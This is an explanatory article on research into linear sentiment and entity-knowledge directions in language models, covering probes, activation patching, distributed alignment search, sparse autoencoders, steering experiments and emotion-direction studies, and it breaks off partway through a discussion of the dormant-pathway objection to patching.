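# Linear directions for sentiment and entity knowledge in language models: the MATS fellowship studies and what they show

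## Directions, probes and causal tests in language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. A recurring idea in the field is that a property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, may correspond to a single direction in the space of activations. Two projects by fellows of the MATS mentorship program tested this idea. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for positive and negative sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of whether a model recognizes the athlete, film, song or city that a question mentions in *Do I Know This Entity?* Both teams also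 altered the activations along the directions they found, to check whether the model's output would change accordingly.

### From tokens to logits

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about 768 numbers. Larger models use longer vectors.

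These vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small, one of the models in the sentiment study, has 12). Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from the same token and from earlier ones, through several units called attention heads, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different symbols, as

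h_new = h_old + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the vector a transformer keeps for each token, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. An experimenter can therefore add or subtract another vector at a chosen layer and token, and every later layer will compute with the altered sum.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute scale. Researchers therefore use the logit difference, the score for one answer token minus the score for the opposing one. If "great" gets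 14 and "terrible" gets 11, the logit difference is 3 in favour of "great". Tigges and colleagues average over five positive and five negative words. They prefer this measure to accuracy because it can detect an intervention that moves the model partway towards the other answer without changing which answer scores higher.

### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction here is a vector d of length 1 in the space of activations. Projecting an activation o onto d means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The result, written o·d, is a number that measures how far o extends along d, and it is negative if o extends the opposite way. The projection also splits the activation into a component (o·d)d along the direction and a remainder o − (o·d)d at right angles to it.

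The direction d need not line up with any one of the 768 or so coordinates of the residual stream. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found were spread over many coordinates. The researchers had expected this because the architecture gives individual coordinates no special role. Someone who inspected the coordinates one by one could easily miss a property represented this way.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode properties of their input as directions in activation space. Versions differ on whether this applies to every property a model uses or only some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only when someone specifies the model, the location inside it, the property and the texts.

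Only 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another in a space of 768 coordinates, but the space can store more properties than that if their directions overlap slightly and any one text involves only a few of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k of m properties are present at once, a number of coordinates proportional to k² log m is enough to store all m and to read each one back, approximately, with a weighted sum. Because the directions overlap, a measurement of one property also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

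### What a probe can show

The standard tool for finding a direction is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher runs the model on labelled examples, say favourable and unfavourable adjectives, and records the activation a at one layer for each. Fitting a logistic regression to these activations gives a weight vector w, and the probe estimates the probability that an example is favourable as 1 / (1 + exp(−w·a)). Dividing w by its length gives the direction. If the probe also does well on held-out examples, that layer's activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

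A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms, from input to activation, from how the model uses it, from activation to output, and a probe tests only the first. Activations for "great" and "terrible" are bound to differ because the words differ, and a probe can detect that difference even if no later layer uses it.

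The best direction for reading a property may differ from the direction along which the model stores it. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a model stores "cat" and "happy" along two overlapping directions. A clean probe for "cat" must be orthogonal to the "happy" direction, because otherwise happy texts without cats would score slightly positive for "cat". The probe therefore tilts away from the "cat" direction itself. For this reason, a good probe may be a poor guide to the direction along which to change the model's activations.

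### Patching, ablation and steering

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires intervening on its activations. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from a run on another input. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "This movie was terrible" and stores its activations, then runs it on "This movie was great", swaps in the stored activation at one layer and one token, and lets the remaining layers finish. The effect is how much the swap changes the logit difference. The prompts need the same number of tokens so that the positions match.

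A full swap carries over everything that distinguishes the two runs at that point. Directional patching replaces only the component along one direction:

o → o − (o·d)d + (o_new·d)d

Here o is the activation in the current run and o_new is the matching activation from the other run. Tigges and colleagues took the method from Atticus Geiger and others, who introduced it together with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns d by optimizing the effect of the patch.

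Directional ablation removes the component and puts nothing in its place:

o → o − (o·d)d

A common variant sets the component to its average over a dataset instead of zero, which keeps the activation closer to what the model normally produces. Ferrando and colleagues also use a permanent version that edits the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they subtract the part that writes along d (W → W − W dᵀd, with d as a row vector), so no layer can add anything in that direction.

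Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

o → o + αd

The experimenter chooses the number α. A negative value pushes towards the opposite end.

A made-up model with only two coordinates is enough to compare these operations. Let its sentiment direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. At the last word of "This movie was great" the activation is o = (2, 1), and at the last word of "This movie was terrible" it is o_new = (−3, 1). The projections are

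o·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

o_new·d = −3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = −1

The component of o along d is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Ablation subtracts this component, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Patching subtracts it too, then adds −1 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (0.2, −1.4). Steering with α = −5 adds (−3, −4) to the original activation, which gives (−1, −3).

| Operation on o | Result | Projection onto d | Projection onto (0.8, −0.6) |
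|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Directional patching | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1 |
| Directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Steering, α = −5 | (−1, −3) | −3 | 1 |
| Full activation patching | (−3, 1) | −1 | −3 |

Suppose that the later layers compute the logit difference between "good" and "bad" by projecting onto d. The difference starts at 2, directional patching changes it to −1, and the model changes its answer. Suppose instead that the later layers project onto (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d. Then none of the three directional operations has any effect, but the full swap still reverses the answer because the two activations also differ along this direction. A probe along d separates the two prompts equally well in both cases, so only the interventions can distinguish the cases.

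Patching takes the size of the change from a run on a real prompt, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses it by setting α. In the table's example, steering with α = −3 would have produced exactly the patched vector, but α = −5 gives a projection of −3, which is lower than it was on either prompt. Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of steering because it can push activations outside the range the model normally produces, and they rely on their patching results when they interpret it.

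Causal tests also have weaknesses. A change in the output shows that later layers depend on the component along d, but not that "sentiment" is the right name for what d carries. A small effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues discusses this as self-repair. Any large enough push may also disturb a model, so both MATS projects repeat their interventions with random directions or randomly chosen latents as a control.

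### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, so the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network, trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and has a fixed direction and an activation value that depends on the input. In the type that Ferrando and colleagues use, the encoder computes a score for every latent and sets it to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction and adds the results to a constant vector, producing an approximate copy of the original activation. Training penalizes the squared error of the copy and the number of latents with non-zero values. The second penalty leads the SAE to represent each activation with few latents, and in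 practice many latents respond to something a person can recognize.

If the linear representation hypothesis holds and each text involves only a few properties, a good dictionary should contain the model's own directions, so latents are treated as candidates for them. The decoder makes these candidates easy to test. It adds directions together, so raising the value of latent j by α is the same as steering with α times that latent's direction. Latents need causal tests as much as probes do, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, which it does imperfectly, and its training doesn't check whether the model's later layers use the directions it finds.

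### Base models and chat models

A base model is trained only to predict text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to answer users. GPT-2 and Pythia, the models in the first sentiment study, are base models, so Tigges and colleagues had to phrase their tasks as text to complete, for instance by putting "Review Sentiment:" after a review and comparing the logits for "Positive" and "Negative". During the later training, developers teach models to decline to answer when they lack information. The entity study needed both kinds of model, since Ferrando and colleagues found their latents with SAEs trained on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 and then used them to steer the chat version. The directions had an effect in the chat version, which is a finding in itself because the later training could have changed how the model represents things.

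### The two MATS projects

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Its cohorts now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and selected scholars can continue for 6 to 12 months in London. During the sentiment project, the program was called SERI MATS and gave fellows funding, lodging and office space in Berkeley for two months. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda supervised both the sentiment and entity knowledge projects.

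MATS lists Curt Tigges and Oskar John Hollinsworth as the fellows on its page for their paper, to which they contributed equally. According to the paper's contribution statement, Hollinsworth investigated the sentiment direction and ran "enough independent experiments to convince us that the direction was causally meaningful". Tigges worked on the circuits, the sets of model components that together carry out a task, and discovered that models also store sentiment at neutral tokens such as commas. Nanda suggested the initial brief and analysed individual neurons. Geiger, a second mentor with more background in causal analysis, proposed testing on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with human labels.

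The fellows on the entity project were Javier Ferrando, also first author of the primer, and Oscar Balcells Obeso, again with equal credit. Their co-authors were Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, first author of the paper that introduced the SAE design they used. Obeso and Nanda had already worked with Andy Arditi and others on a 2024 study of how chat models refuse harmful requests. The weight-editing form of ablation comes from that study.

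The sentiment paper first appeared in October 2023. A revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), came out in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. The revision added a test on longer reviews from the Internet Movie Database and repeated the main findings in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models. The entity paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, followed in 2024, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) selected it for an oral presentation in 2025.

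## Finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

There was already some reason to expect a direction for sentiment, because in 2017 Alec Radford and others had found a single neuron that tracked it in an older kind of network. To look for one in GPT-2 and Pythia, Tigges and colleagues built a small dataset in which every prompt follows the same template:

I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is

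The adjective and verb in each review are either both favourable ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both unfavourable ("horrible", "hated"). There are eight verbs and 85 adjectives, with 55 of the adjectives used for fitting directions and 30 for testing them. The researchers wanted the simplest task that their smallest models could do just by predicting the next word. The model should continue a favourable review with a word like "great" or "amazing", and an unfavourable one with a word like "terrible" or "awful".

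The template also makes the activations easy to compare. The text before the adjective is the same in every prompt, and the activation at the adjective can't depend on the verb, which comes later, so any difference between two activations there comes from the adjective. The researchers fitted their directions to these activations and kept the verbs for testing.

The training set has only 55 adjectives, each a point in a 768-dimensional space. Unless those points line up in some special way, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly whatever their labels, so success on them is almost no evidence of a sentiment direction. The evidence has to come from words not used in the fitting.

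### Five ways to fit a direction

The mean difference is the simplest method. It averages the activations of the favourable adjectives, averages those of the unfavourable ones, and subtracts:

d = mean(a, favourable) − mean(a, unfavourable)

Logistic regression also uses the labels. It fits the linear probe described earlier, and the direction is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

K-means and principal component analysis (PCA) both find a direction without using the labels. K-means with two groups starts with two guessed centres, assigns each activation to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The k-means direction runs from one centre to the other, and someone has to check afterwards which end is positive. PCA returns the direction along which the activations vary most.

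DAS requires labels showing which prompts are favourable, but it chooses a direction by its effect on the model's output. It adjusts the direction until swapping the component along it changes the predicted next word as much as possible (see the next section).

These methods can find different directions. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, the first for sentiment and the second for how common the word is. Two favourable adjectives sit at (2, 3) and (2, −3), and two unfavourable ones at (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). The group averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the mean difference is (4, 0), which lies entirely along the sentiment coordinate. Logistic regression finds the same direction. But the words vary more in the second coordinate, so PCA returns (0, 1), and the best split into two groups separates common words from rare ones.

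PCA and K-means can find a sentiment direction only if sentiment is the main way the words differ. This was apparently true in GPT-2 small, although the researchers had made it likely by choosing adjectives that nearly all express a judgement. Neither method uses labels, but the word list already contains a good deal of human knowledge about sentiment.

### How closely the directions agree

For two directions of length 1, the cosine similarity is the projection of one onto the other. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Tigges and colleagues report these values for GPT-2 small's first layer:

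| | DAS | K-means | Logistic regression | Mean difference | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| K-means | 0.73 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |

They conclude that the five results are "noisy approximations of the same singular direction". The five directions agree far more closely than chance would predict. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04, while the lowest cosine between any two of the five is 0.73. But a cosine of 0.73 still means an angle of 43 degrees, so the geometric match is loose.

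The cosine similarity of 0.99 between the logistic regression and mean-difference directions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the two groups are the same size, the first step in fitting a logistic regression from zero points exactly along the mean difference, and a strong penalty on large weights keeps the final direction close to it. The agreement between methods that use labels and methods that don't is better evidence, because those methods could easily have disagreed. Still, all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives, so their directions may all reflect peculiarities of that list.

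For the 2024 revision, Tigges and colleagues repeated the comparison in other models. In Pythia-2.8b, the values were again high, from 0.70 to above 0.99. But in StableLM-3B, the K-means direction had a cosine of only 0.30 with the DAS direction and 0.48 with the logistic regression direction, and in Gemma-2B the values among those three methods were between 0.46 and 0.55. All of these values are far above chance, so the directions have something in common. But a cosine of 0.30 is an angle of 73 degrees, so it is hard to describe the K-means and DAS directions in StableLM-3B as one direction plus noise. The comparison covers only the first layer, and the methods may agree better in later layers.

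### Words outside the template

The two K-means centres can also be used to sort new words by which centre is nearer. In GPT-2 small, this sorted the held-out adjectives perfectly up to layer 9 and the verbs perfectly from layer 1 to layer 11. The verbs are the better test because they are a different part of speech in a different position, so the direction can't be specific to adjectives in one position. But the scores are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only about a dozen test items, and "loved" and "hated" express sentiment about as plainly as verbs can. The method already sorted 83% of the verbs correctly before the first layer, using only the vectors that the model looks up for each word. The result is therefore mostly evidence about word meanings, and little evidence about whether the model has understood a review.

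A second template was harder: "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very". K-means accuracy was 50% before the first layer of GPT-2 small, reached 84% at layer 6 and fell to about 61% by layer 10. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, it stayed near 50% through layer 5 and peaked at 95% at layer 11. A more general representation of sentiment seems to form in the middle layers. But accuracy varies sharply between adjacent layers (79% at layer 4 of GPT-2 small, then 58% at layer 5), so the exact peaks probably mean little.

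Tigges and colleagues then tested the directions on ordinary web text from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They projected tokens onto each direction in GPT-2 small's first layer, divided the range of values into 20 equal bands, and sampled 20 tokens from each band. They asked GPT-4 to label each sampled token positive, neutral or negative, given about 20 tokens of context. Most tokens at one end were labelled negative, most at the other end positive, and most in the wide middle neutral. Among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end, classifications based on the direction matched GPT-4's labels for 78% of tokens when the direction was found with K-means, 80% with the mean difference, 81% with PCA, 86% with DAS and 89% with logistic regression.

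This test is much further from the template than the verbs were. The tokens with extreme projections include nouns, medical terms and proper names, and a direction fitted to film adjectives might not have worked on any of them. But the accuracy figures cover only about one token in 500. The researchers interpret the wide neutral middle as a sign of superposition, in which the directions for other properties overlap with this one, so a small projection may have nothing to do with sentiment. GPT-4's labels are also not quite ground truth, and the researchers gave them only "a cursory human sanity check".

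The revision changed the figures to between 81% and 91%, but it lists the same five numbers for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b, so one set is probably a copying error. For Gemma-2B, the revision reports 92.8% with K-means and 92.9% with DAS, although the cosine between the two directions was only 0.55. Two quite different directions can evidently pick out positive and negative tokens equally well, so high accuracy on this test doesn't establish that there is only one sentiment direction.

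In a less formal test on French, the researchers coloured each token in the opening of a French edition of *Harry Potter* by its projection onto a direction fitted to English adjectives. In the middle layers of Pythia, the colours looked right to them on phrases such as "gris et triste" ("grey and sad"). The first couple of layers showed no such pattern, probably because the tokenizer breaks French words into awkward pieces that the model has to reassemble. If the pattern is real, the direction can't depend on English spelling. But the researchers judged the colours by eye, without an accuracy figure, and they warn that this kind of inspection can produce illusions. The models are also poor at French.

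### Negated words

Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples in which negation reverses a word's sentiment, like "Don't doubt it", where "doubt" is part of a reassurance. They compared the projection at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. If the direction only captured how positive a word is in isolation, the projection at "doubt" would stay negative throughout the model. In their illustration, "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" and "fail" in "You never fail" start negative and become positive after a few layers, while "like" in "I don't like you" changes from positive to negative.

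| Method | Agreement with GPT-4 at the extremes | Negated words that change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% |
| DAS | 86% | 96% |
| K-means | 78% | 96% |
| Mean difference | 80% | 89% |
| PCA | 81% | 78% |

The counts ranged from 21 to all 27 examples. The size of the change also varied, and the medians for PCA and the mean difference were each less than half the median for DAS. Logistic regression and the mean difference had median changes of 86% and 45% on the paper's scale, which is strange if they are nearly the same direction. A small angle between two directions may matter more in layer 10 than in layer 1, where the researchers measured the cosine.

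Of the correlational tests, this one gives the most evidence about what the model computes. The word stays the same while its projection changes, so some component between layers 1 and 10 must be combining the word with its negation and writing the result along this axis. But the table has no matching figure for the same words without a negation, so we can't tell how often the sign would change anyway as activations drift from layer to layer.

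Nanda's analysis of individual neurons offers a partial mechanism. Most neurons in GPT-2 small write almost nothing along the sentiment direction, but a few write a lot, and several of those respond to negation or contrast. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, another to negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", and a third to "but" after "not bad". To trace the "hesitate" neuron's inputs, he compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". One input came from an early-layer attention head that attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". The paper calls these examples anecdotal, but they are what we would expect if the model updates sentiment along a shared axis.

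Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the same check in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They fitted directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then varied only the dose in prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to dangerous. The projections onto the emotion directions changed with the dose. No emotional word changed, so directions that only reflected word meanings could not produce this result.

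### One bipolar axis or two directions

Calling the axis bipolar assumes that positive and negative sentiment are opposite ends of one thing. The model might instead store a positive direction p and a separate negative direction n, and subtracting the average of one group from that of the other would still produce what looks like a single axis. Tigges and colleagues argue that the distinction is not well defined. They report that there is also a direction for "valenced words", words with an emotional charge of either kind. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then

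p = x + y and n = x − y

and going the other way,

x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2

An activation containing an amount α of p and β of n can therefore be written in either form:

αp + βn = (α + β)x + (α − β)y

The sum α + β measures how emotionally charged the word is, and the difference α − β measures whether it is more positive or negative. Suppose that "bittersweet" has α = β = 1 and "table" has α = β = 0. Both have zero sentiment on y, so only x distinguishes them.

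The algebra is correct, but it only shows that two descriptions of a plane are equivalent, and a plane has two dimensions. If sentiment is one direction, that has to mean the model mostly relies on y when it judges whether something is good or bad. The algebra also doesn't determine how large x is compared with y, which has to be measured. The product p·n equals |x|² − |y|², so if x and y are equally long, p and n are at right angles, as two unrelated properties would be. If x is much shorter, p and n point in nearly opposite directions and a single axis captures almost everything. The researchers came closest to measuring this when they let DAS learn subspaces with more dimensions, which improved its results on the training task but not on a different one.

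Tigges and colleagues also doubted whether the direction was universal. A model might use several directions for different kinds of sentiment task, such as one for the quality of a film and another for a character's mood, and the direction they found might only be what these have most in common. If the directions overlapped, an average of them could pass every test above. Researchers often see a latent split into several more specific ones when they enlarge an SAE's dictionary, and Tigges and colleagues suspect that sentiment would split too.

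### Valence and arousal in later models

Psychologists commonly describe emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Several studies in 2026 looked for these two dimensions in larger models, which is relevant to both doubts above.

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a valence axis without positive or negative labels. He took about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the model's activations for each category, and applied PCA to the nine averages. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a random positive sentence from a set of film reviews scored higher on this axis than a random negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. Using only the nine emotion words instead of the passages gave 50%, no better than guessing.

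Radwan also reports that the valence axis is almost orthogonal to directions from contrasting pairs, with an average absolute cosine of 0.038. His introduction says that the comparison was "on identical concepts", but his later description says that he compared the axis with directions for about 100 binary categorical concepts, using a method that Kiho Park and others had developed for extracting such directions from pairs of words. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of coordinates are nearly orthogonal anyway, so the low cosine mainly shows that valence is not one of those concepts. It does not measure the angle between his axis and a positive-minus-negative sentiment direction, so it is not evidence against the sentiment direction in GPT-2.

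Radwan's causal evidence is also weaker than it first appears. He removed the axis from three models' activations and used a separate probe to read sentiment from the result. The probe's accuracy fell by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, compared with at most 0.88 for random directions. This shows that the probe relies on the axis but doesn't establish that the models' own answers do. When Radwan added the axis back to steer generated text, it worked in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma.

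The problem in the four-adjective example also occurred in one of his failures. When he applied the method to a network for brain recordings of people watching emotional videos, joy and fear both scored high on the resulting axis. The nine averages seem to have differed most in arousal, so PCA found arousal instead of valence.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied the overall shape of emotion representations. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations from correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a probe to distinguish them and used its accuracy as the distance between them. A two-dimensional map of these distances looks like a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. The map matched human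 ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

The formula p = x + y, n = x − y would produce roughly a V. Emotional charge increases up both arms, and the arms differ in the sign of y. If arousal is something like the "valenced words" direction, the V suggests that x is large enough to matter and that a single sentiment axis leaves out part of the structure.

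The bend also raises the question of whether straight directions are the right description. Choi and Weber found that measuring distances along the V gave a better one-dimensional ordering of the emotions than measuring straight across, but made almost no difference with two or more dimensions. They describe the space as nearly flat and say linear methods are still workable. They also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma. That figure may be partly due to how they measured distance. Gemma's probes were more than 90% accurate on average. If every pair of emotions is almost equally easy to separate, the points are almost equally far apart, which requires nearly as many dimensions as there are emotions.

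In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the method closest to the GPT-2 one. They computed the mean difference between each of 27 emotions and neutral text in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first principal component of these vectors correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. They describe the layout as a circle, not a V. This may be partly because they subtracted the neutral category, which forms the point of the V, from every vector.

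Valence and arousal were hard to separate in their steering experiments. Pushing Llama towards positive valence raised the arousal of its text by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and pushing it towards negative valence also raised arousal, by 0.22. Steering along the arousal axis hardly changed valence. This asymmetry is probably because people rate both strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language as more exciting than neutral language.

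The 171 emotion directions in Claude suggest that sentiment does split further in a large model. The directions for "angry", "sad" and "afraid" are all negative, but they raise the scores of different words. "Angry" raises "rage" and "fury", "sad" raises "grief" and "tears", and "afraid" raises "panic" and "terror". Choi and Weber note that the first principal component of the Claude directions correlates with valence at 0.81. This is close to the alternative that Tigges and colleagues raised, that the sentiment direction is what many more specific directions have in common. However, none of these 2026 results come from GPT-2 or Pythia, and models that small may not distinguish the emotions as finely.

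## Changing a model's output along the sentiment direction

A direction can track sentiment closely without affecting the model's answers. To test for an effect, Tigges and colleagues swapped the component of the model's activations along each fitted direction between favourable and unfavourable reviews, then measured how much the model's answer changed. The result depended heavily on the fitting method. The direction found with DAS reversed about three times as many answers on real reviews as any other, but researchers disagree about how to interpret directions found that way.

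### How DAS learns a direction

DAS searches for the direction whose swap has the largest effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Pair a favourable review with an unfavourable one and choose a starting direction θ of length 1.
2. Run the model on both reviews and record the activations at the adjective.
3. Swap the components along θ between the two runs by directional patching.
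4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how strongly the logits favour the answer that matches the swapped-in component.
5. Adjust θ slightly to increase that preference, keep its length at 1, and repeat.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Step 5 uses gradient descent, which uses the later layers to compute how a small change in θ would affect the logits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this as an efficient alternative to testing many candidate locations one by one.

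A probe is fitted to recorded activations, and the later layers play no part in the fitting. A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose that the remaining layers are linear. Let δ be the difference between the two activations in a pair, and let g be the vector of sensitivities of the logit difference to each coordinate. Patching along a unit direction d changes the logit difference by

(δ·d)(g·d)

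δ·d is the distance between the two prompts along d, and g·d is the rate at which the output changes along d. The mean difference method uses only δ. DAS maximizes the product of δ·d and g·d, and the best d lies exactly halfway between δ and g. If δ and g point the same way, the two methods agree. The larger the angle between δ and g, the further the DAS direction is from δ, the direction in which the prompts differ.

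### Patching toy reviews and real ones

The main patching tests used Pythia-1.4b. On the toy film reviews, the researchers patched at the adjective and the verb, with adjectives they had not used to fit the direction.

They also ran a harder test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, still using the directions found from the toy adjectives. They reduced the dataset's labels to positive and negative, took the unique phrases from its test portion, and put each phrase into the frame "Review Text: …, Review Sentiment:". They dropped the 17% of examples that Pythia-1.4b misclassified, then paired each positive phrase with a negative one of the same token length, which gave 460 pairs. Because of this filtering, the results describe only phrases that the model already classified correctly.

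The table gives the shift and the flip rate for each dataset. The shift is the average change in the logit difference, scaled so that at 100% the difference has the same size but the opposite sign, and at 50% it is zero. The flip rate is the share of examples in which the sign changes.

| Direction | Toy shift | Toy flips | Treebank shift | Treebank flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
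| DAS, 2 dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, 3 dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Each figure comes from the layer where that method worked best, which somewhat inflates all the figures. But the layer for the random direction was chosen the same way, and that direction still had almost no effect, so the fitted directions clearly affect the output. The toy flip rates are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests the test set had 22 prompts or a small multiple of that. If it had 22, the difference between 95.5% and 100% is one prompt.

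The Treebank flip rates range from 12.3% to 53.5%, although all of these directions are supposed to approximate the same thing. Part of this gap comes from the measure. If an example's logit difference starts at 3, a shift of 30.8%, the average for logistic regression, leaves it at about 1.2, and a shift of 47.0%, the average for DAS, leaves it at about 0.2. DAS therefore brings the typical example close to zero, where a slightly larger shift produces many more flips. DAS's average shift is about 1.5 times that of logistic regression, but its flip rate is 3 times as high. Even so, it would be a mistake to quote 53.5% as the causal strength of "the" sentiment direction, because the mean difference is an equally good candidate and flips 17.4%.

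For the adjectives used in fitting, no unit direction has a larger average gap δ·d than the mean difference. The formula above therefore suggests that DAS does better because it points more towards whatever the later layers respond to. DAS may be a better estimate of the direction that the model reads, or it may have found a direction that changes the output but that the model hardly uses on ordinary text. The shift of 109.8% on the toy reviews is a small hint of the second possibility, because it is slightly larger than the real opposite review would produce. Paired toy reviews differ only at the adjective and the verb, so replacing everything at those words in an early layer should give a shift of about 100%.

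DAS can also learn a two- or three-dimensional subspace, so that the patch swaps several components at once. The extra dimensions made almost no difference to the toy shift, but the Treebank flip rate fell to 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. With 460 pairs, the sampling error is roughly 2 percentage points, so the first drop may be partly chance, but the second is too large to be explained by chance. The extra dimensions probably captured peculiarities of the toy template. This is some evidence that one dimension is enough, but DAS could not have learned from the toy data any second kind of sentiment that occurs in real reviews and scarcely varies among the toy adjectives.

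Patching also transferred best to the Treebank at layers near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues argue that if the direction were just a property of individual word vectors, one might expect the first or last layer to work best. They suggest that the model forms more abstract concepts in its middle layers, but call this speculative.

### Steering GPT-2 small

The researchers also steered GPT-2 small by adding a negative multiple of the sentiment direction to the residual stream at the first layer while the model generated text. The prompt began "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it" and broke off after "just very". They tried coefficients from 0 to −20 and had GPT-4 label the continuations, which became gradually more negative and were extremely negative by −17. The text stayed fairly coherent.

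The researchers' concern about unnatural activations seems justified. In their plot of GPT-2 small's word vectors, the positive and negative adjectives all lie within about 1.5 of the centre along the main axis. If the steering direction had length 1, a coefficient of −17 would be many times the natural difference between positive and negative adjectives. The researchers took some reassurance from the smoothness of the change. But they tested only one prompt, steered it only one way, and did not try a random direction for comparison, so the patching results are much stronger evidence.

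### The dormant pathway objection

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that even a successful patch can be misleading. Makelov and Lange were also MATS fellows. Their concern is with directions that combine two parts:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
- A dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

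Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum does, because it turns a difference in activations along the disconnected direction into a change that lies partly along the dormant direction.

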